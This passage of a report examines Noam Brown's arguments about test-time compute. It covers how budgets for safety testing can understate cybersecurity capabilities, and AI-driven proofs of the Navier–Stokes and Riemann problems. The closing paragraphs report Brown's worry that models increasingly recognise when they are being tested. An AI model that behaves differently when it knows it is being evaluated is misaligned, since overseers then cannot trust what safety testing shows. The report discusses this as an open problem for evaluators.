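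His argument wrongly assumed that Deep Think was the already public Gemini 3 Pro with more computation. Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro about a week later, and Swagath (2026), in *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms*, describes the upgraded Deep Think as the technical foundation of 3.1 Pro. Mowshowitz concludes that Deep Think had been running on 3.1 Pro all along. Brown could not have known this. But it meant that outsiders could not have reproduced the upgrade by spending more on Gemini 3 Pro, and that Google had put a new model into use without a risk report.

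Mowshowitz saw a problem even if Brown's assumption was correct. If Google's scaffold was no better than what outsiders could build, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with such a scaffold at its release. If Google's was better, it needed its own tests. He added that much of the difficulty of using $1,000 of inference well is working out how, so a product that does it automatically helps people who could never have built a scaffold themselves. Brown had acknowledged this only briefly, saying that such a product makes good scaffolds easier for casual users to get.

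The results Google eventually published partly supported Brown's view of the risk. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) puts the model below every critical capability level, based mostly on tests in Deep Think mode. In cybersecurity, Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary mode after accounting for inference costs, and showed no greater ability even at high levels of inference. This is reassuring about Deep Think, but it fits poorly with the idea that more inference makes a model more capable, since the extra inference apparently didn't help here.

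### What happens when testers raise the budget

The best outside evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It recorded how many tasks models solved as it raised their token budget. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models needed at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks, and up to 50 million for some of them. The latest models were still improving beyond 100 million.

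The token budget also changed the estimates of how long a task models can complete. AISI uses an 80% horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the best models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so testing only at the smaller one would have underestimated both what the models could do and how fast they were improving.

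McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI describe a wider set of tests in detail in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). AISI's summary draws on the same experiments, so the two should not count as independent confirmation. The researchers ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks and added earlier AISI data from two cybersecurity tests, for 12 models in all. In the main experiment, each model made ten attempts at each task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. When its working text grew too long, the model replaced the older part with a summary. In half the attempts, it received automatic feedback on whether each answer was right.

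The table gives the average gain from going beyond the largest budget that published evaluations typically use.

| Benchmark | Typical budget, tokens | Budget tested, tokens | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
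| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The gains in software are small because published evaluations already use budgets of at least 1 million tokens. More tokens still help there, and AISI reports an improvement of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, scores hardly moved even though the budget rose more than 600-fold.

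The large gains call for some caution because the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, and an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even when the model had no way of knowing which one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when models got feedback on whether each answer was correct and 8.3 points when they didn't. Someone with a real question usually can't give that feedback and also has to choose among the answers, so they would gain less than 8.3 points.

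The FrontierMath results support Brown's claim that fixed budgets hide progress. The two oldest models levelled off early as budgets grew, while newer ones generally kept improving. But McFadyen and colleagues attribute most of the progress between generations to models solving harder tasks, and solving them more reliably. Reductions in token use were less consistent. Brown's example, GPT-5.5 reaching similar scores with less thinking, is one of these reductions, so it isn't typical of the models they tested.

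### Choosing a budget and projecting beyond it

Brown's argument doesn't establish whether the right budget is $1,000 or $10 million. For safety, a tester can start from what a plausible attacker could afford, but that amount would be very different for a criminal and a government, and falling prices would soon make any dollar figure out of date.

METR, in a note on measures of ability that cites Brown's criticism, describes a way to let human performance set the budget. Its "expenditure horizon" is the largest budget at which an agent still does at least as well as a person given the same money:

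x* = sup{x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}

Here s_A(x) is the agent's score with a budget of x, and s_H(x) is the human's. Agents tend to lead at small budgets and people at large ones, so the curves usually cross. If the agent leads at every budget, the curves never cross and the measure fails in the case that would worry a safety tester most.

METR considers a single score at a reasonable budget good enough when a curve flattens early, as it does for HealthBench. Brown agrees that scores on some tests, such as those of factual recall, barely change with compute. His proposal has little downside in such cases, since a flat curve is useful information. But McFadyen and colleagues warn that a different scaffold might raise a score that looks flat in theirs.

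Projecting results to larger budgets is the weakest part of Brown's plan. He says scores climb smoothly over 100 million tokens, and he suggested to No Priors that academics study how far that trend can be extended. But the trend is an average over many tasks. For a dangerous ability, a single task may matter most, and success on one task can come abruptly. Suppose an attack works only if all ten of its steps succeed. If more computation raises the chance of success at each step from 50% to 90%, the chance of completing the attack rises from 0.1% to 35%. A tester with the smaller budget would probably see only failures.

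AISI tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so counting only completed attacks at 2.5 million tokens would have given a score of zero and no trend to extrapolate. AISI had divided the attack into 32 steps, so partial progress was visible earlier. This suggests that projections should use such milestones wherever a task has them.

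Human working time may also help testers see in advance that a token budget is too small. Across cybersecurity and software tasks, AISI finds that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly as human time to the power 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. An hour's work takes millions of tokens and a week's takes billions. However, token use varies widely around this trend, and AISI still lists forecasting from smaller runs as an open problem.

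### Adoption by December 2026

Independent testers have moved furthest in this direction. AISI now evaluates models at several budgets and is trying to define the smallest one that gives an informative result. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, lists a cost beside each score, such as 77% at $0.96 a task for Gemini 3.1 Pro on ARC-AGI-2. Brown praised ARC-AGI for this in February and said few other benchmarks did it. AISI began publishing on the problem in March, so neither effort began because of his June essay.

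Developers have only partly made this change. OpenAI published a curve of success against test-time compute for its result on the Erdős unit-distance problem in May 2026, and AISI says that leading providers, which it does not name, are adopting the kind of reporting it recommends. Brown's safety argument depends most on companies writing budgets into their capability thresholds, and there is little sign that they have done so. Google came close in February when it accounted for inference costs in its cybersecurity tests of Deep Think, but its model card gives no figure for the "high levels of inference" it tried.

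## Forecasts of progress in mathematics and towards AGI

In late 2021, Brown told Ilya Sutskever that AGI was more than ten years away. According to TubeGraph's summary of his interview with the venture capital firm Redpoint, his main reason was that nobody had a general method for scaling test-time compute. Pretraining was making models smarter, but they still struggled with tic-tac-toe, and he doubted that more pretraining alone would lead to superintelligence. To his surprise, Sutskever agreed and was already interested in test-time compute.

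Brown thought this problem would take at least a decade to solve, but it took two or three years. The turning point came around October 2023, when his team at OpenAI let a model think for longer and it began to try different strategies, break problems into parts and correct its own mistakes. These behaviors impressed him even more than the better scores. He came to believe that none of the remaining research problems would be harder than the ones already solved.

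His ten-year forecast for AGI runs until late 2031, so it could still turn out to be right. He was wrong about how long one obstacle would last.

### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

On 19 July 2025 Brown announced on X that an experimental OpenAI model had achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. It solved five of the six problems for 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold threshold, under the same time limits as the contestants and without the internet or other tools. Brown stressed that it was a general reasoning model, not one built for the contest, and that new techniques had made it much better at tasks whose results are hard to check. He expected the trend to continue and thought AI was close to "substantially contributing to scientific discovery".

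Prediction markets had indicated that a gold medal was unlikely that year. Alexander Wei, who led the project, had forecast in 2021 that models would score 30% on MATH by July 2025, a level Minerva passed in 2022.

Three former Olympiad medallists hired by OpenAI marked its solutions independently and then agreed on every score. Google DeepMind, whose Deep Think also scored 35, had the Olympiad's own coordinators mark its work. OpenAI posted its solutions, so other mathematicians could check the marking but not how the model had produced the answers. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that results depend heavily on the format, since a team does better if its members can work together on each problem and submit only their best answer, or if it can withdraw quietly after failing. He declined to comment on any result whose method the company had not disclosed in advance. A year later,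 Brown made a similar complaint about scores published without a stated budget.

The two companies also disagreed about the timing of their announcements. OpenAI announced its result just after the closing ceremony, while Google waited until the following Monday. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that his company had respected the organisers' request to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. Brown replied that a board member had asked OpenAI only to wait until after the ceremony, and that it had done so. Both accounts may be true, because OpenAI was not part of the official process. Brown said the organisers had invited OpenAI to a version of the contest in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, but had never offered it the ordinary version.

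Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, thought the result showed little new. The score gave a poor idea of the model's limits, since the model got full marks on five problems and produced no solution to the sixth. Wei was encouraged even by that failure, because the model had recognised that it didn't have a correct answer. That ability matters in research, where there is no answer key.

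Brown's claim that the model was general has held up fairly well. In August 2025 he wrote that the same model was also OpenAI's best at competitive programming, which a model trained narrowly on Olympiad proofs probably would not have been. Bain Capital Ventures' *'Begin Proof' with Noam Brown* also credits the company's models with gold medals at the informatics Olympiad and the ICPC, a contest for university programmers. But mathematics and programming both have definite right answers. Experts may take hours to mark an Olympiad proof, as Brown noted, but they can usually agree on whether it is correct.

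Brown and his co-workers were cautious about the medal's significance, telling Sequoia Capital that contests were stepping stones and that a large gap remained between the Olympiad and research breakthroughs.

### Problems ranked by human time

Brown estimates that gap by asking how long a skilled person needs for the hardest problems that models can solve. 许, in *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！OpenAI核心研究员：除了自我进化，更可怕的是AI正学会“隐藏自己*, a Chinese report on his September 2026 interview with Patel, gives his figures and his view that the time rises roughly tenfold each year. Starting from the 2025 Olympiad, that means

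human time = 100 minutes × 10^(year − 2025)

The last three rows of the table apply this formula.

| Problems | Time a skilled human needs |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 5 seconds |
| MATH (competition problems) | 1 minute |
| AIME | 10 minutes |
| Mathematical Olympiad, 2025 | 100 minutes |
| Projection for 2026 | 17 hours |
| Projection for 2027 | 170 hours |
| Projection for 2028 | 1,700 hours |

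A tenfold rise each year is a doubling every 3.6 months, slightly faster than METR's latest trend. The projection reaches about ten months of full-time work in 2028, roughly when Brown expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven of these problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for solving each.

Human time is a rough measure of difficulty. Olympiad contestants get four and a half hours for three problems, or 90 minutes each, so the 100 minutes is close to the average time available for each of the six problems. Yet the model solved five of them and made no progress on the sixth. Examiners also choose problems they know a student can finish, whereas nobody knows how long an open problem will take to solve or whether the chosen approach can work.

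A Millennium Prize problem is even harder to place on this scale. Patel equates the 130 billion tokens used on the Navier–Stokes problem with 4,000 years of full-time human thought, or about 8 million hours, which the formula doesn't reach until around 2032. If the measure covers only the last step, after other mathematicians have found most of the method, that step might take an expert only a year. So Brown needed a separate judgement about the problem to arrive at 2028.

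Similarly, in the interview The Transcript Desk published, he says AI could probably already write "pretty thought-provoking short stories" and that the main difficulty with a novel is the length of the task. A novel runs to at least 100,000 tokens and takes a person a long time to write. But length may not be the only obstacle, since a writer can't check a chapter the way a mathematician checks a step in a proof.

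### Mathematical results in 2026

AI moved quickly from contest mathematics to research. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which says that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane grows only slightly faster than n. According to No Priors, Brown took the result as a sign of abilities that even a public model such as GPT-5.5 can show with enough compute and a good scaffold. The result came ten months after he wrote that AI was close to contributing to discovery.

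The Navier–Stokes result followed in September. These equations describe how fluids move, and the prize problem asks whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that it can stop being smooth. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest, which forms a vortex that spirals inward, stretches and shrinks. The fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time while its total energy stays finite. The official problem statement allows a smooth outside force. The hard part was making the breakdown come from the fluid's own motion, because an infinite force would easily produce infinite speed.

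OpenAI started the work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. It gave some groups of agents the versions of the problem that ask for a proof of smoothness and others the versions that ask for a disproof. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours solving a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, or internal friction. OpenAI's staff then moved agents over from other problems, gave them the Euler solution and passed useful ideas between groups. They also switched to a newer version of the model partway through. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first launch, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean.

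Brown was surprised too. He reports that two weeks before the result he had made a bet with a researcher at a leading AI lab who thought such a result would not come until after 2027. Brown bet that it would come sooner, but he had still expected it to take longer than it did. He also said that someone involved in the work used to feel confident forecasting AI twelve months ahead and would now forecast only three.

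#### Who deserves the credit

Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had solved a version of the Euler problem with help from several companies' models. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had learned of their approach and rushed to use it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that he also raised the possibility that private material from their work in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had played a part.

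OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, and that nobody had accessed the pair's user data to solve the problem. It could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models, but called this unlikely. It also acknowledged that the pair were first on their version of the Euler problem, which, unlike OpenAI's, includes an outside force. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the approaches "appear to be different". But Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said this of Euler only: the model had solved it by totally different means, while its Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's.

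The similarity has a plausible innocent explanation. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, both teams relied heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had learned to combine an infinite series of well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. Their combined outside force was still not smooth enough for the prize, and the AI systems solved that remaining problem. This doesn't settle Buckmaster's complaint, but it bears on Brown's forecast because the agents built on years of human work.

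Later evidence partly supports Brown's view that using many agents deserves at most 10% of the credit. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the results OpenAI released on 6 October for 372 open problems. The problems took about three hours each of ordinary ChatGPT Pro compute on average, or very roughly 1 million to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000, which rules out huge groups of agents. OpenAI counts 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. But it had tried about 4,000, so the model made progress on fewer than one in ten. The failures might include problems that need much more computation or many more agents.

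The cost also shows how far test-time compute has already grown. In the Redpoint interview, Brown said that a ChatGPT query cost about a penny and that people would pay millions of dollars for answers to important problems, which left room for a 100-million-fold increase. The software developer Simon Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens used across OpenAI's attempts would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes share comes to $6.5 million. A single project has therefore used up the whole increase Brown described, and using ten times as much compute would cost tens of millions of dollars unless prices fall.

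#### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, one of Brown's 2024 examples of an answer worth paying for, is also a Millennium Prize problem. It implies that the number of primes up to n never differs from a simple estimate by much more than √n. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on one line. Mathematicians already know that these zeros lie less than 1/2 from the line.

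In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had tried and failed to solve the problem but had improved a related result in the process. In October, an AI produced a proof that the zeros lie at most 3/8 from the line. Human experts worked through the proof, and one called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

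On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis, along with a more general version. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof checkers. The same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's.

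In a letter quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes how he and Claude divided the work. He had the idea of combining two approaches from a simplified problem, and he guided Claude to a setting where they might work for the real one. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Because a specialist worked with the model, the result does not show what Claude could have done alone.

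Hardly anyone expected it. A week earlier, the forecast for a proof on the forecasting site Metaculus was still around 2035, down from the 2040s in July. Brown's forecast of 2028 for a first Millennium Prize problem was closer, though still about two years late. His formula did worse, since it gives 17 hours of skilled human work for 2026 and experts had spent vastly longer than that on both problems.

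A proof can also appear long before anyone understands it. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects the proof to hold up, but thinks mathematicians will probably need years to explain its ideas and reconstruct them. Forecasts like Brown's cover when a proof will appear but leave out this later work.

### From mathematics to AI research

As of December 2026, Brown's other 2024 examples, a new cancer drug and "breakthrough batteries", have had no comparable success. 许 reports that Brown now says mathematics is limited almost entirely by thinking and has clear goals and easily checked results, which would explain the difference. A drug has to go through trials, and a battery has to survive years of charging.

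He applies the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. He thinks the mathematical results make this a serious prospect, but AI research also depends on experiments, and he still sees waiting for their results as the main bottleneck. He would not rule out a speed-up of anywhere from 50% to tenfold, and considers even threefold enormous, but he doubts that progress will become 100 times faster overnight. He said on No Priors that self-improvement was already happening gradually, through changes in how researchers work.

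A simple formula shows why waiting matters so much. If a fraction w of a project is spent waiting for experiments and AI makes everything else s times faster, the whole project speeds up by

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

Suppose AI makes the thinking 100 times faster. The project then runs 2.9 times as fast if experiments originally took a third of the time, and 9.2 times as fast if they took a tenth. Brown's range is therefore reasonable if waiting for experiments takes up a substantial share of the work. The calculation assumes that this share, w, stays fixed, but it may not, because better researchers choose better experiments and need fewer of them. Brown says that a company employing the world's smartest people would not progress 100 times more slowly with a hundredth of the computing power.

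He also points out that self-improvement only requires AI to be good at making a better learner, not at everything, and AI research has plenty of measurable targets. A threefold speed-up would also matter a great deal in a field already moving this fast. If models' abilities grow tenfold in a year, as they do on his scale of human time, three years of progress in one would mean thousandfold growth.

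Brown expects companies' internal models to get further ahead of the models they release, because a company gains more from using its best model for research as progress speeds up, and releasing it could help competitors. So outsiders may find it harder to follow further progress.

He is also worried about alignment, which means making sure AI systems pursue what people want. He says models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested, and that researchers still have no reliable way to show that a model is aligned before they rely on it to build the next one.
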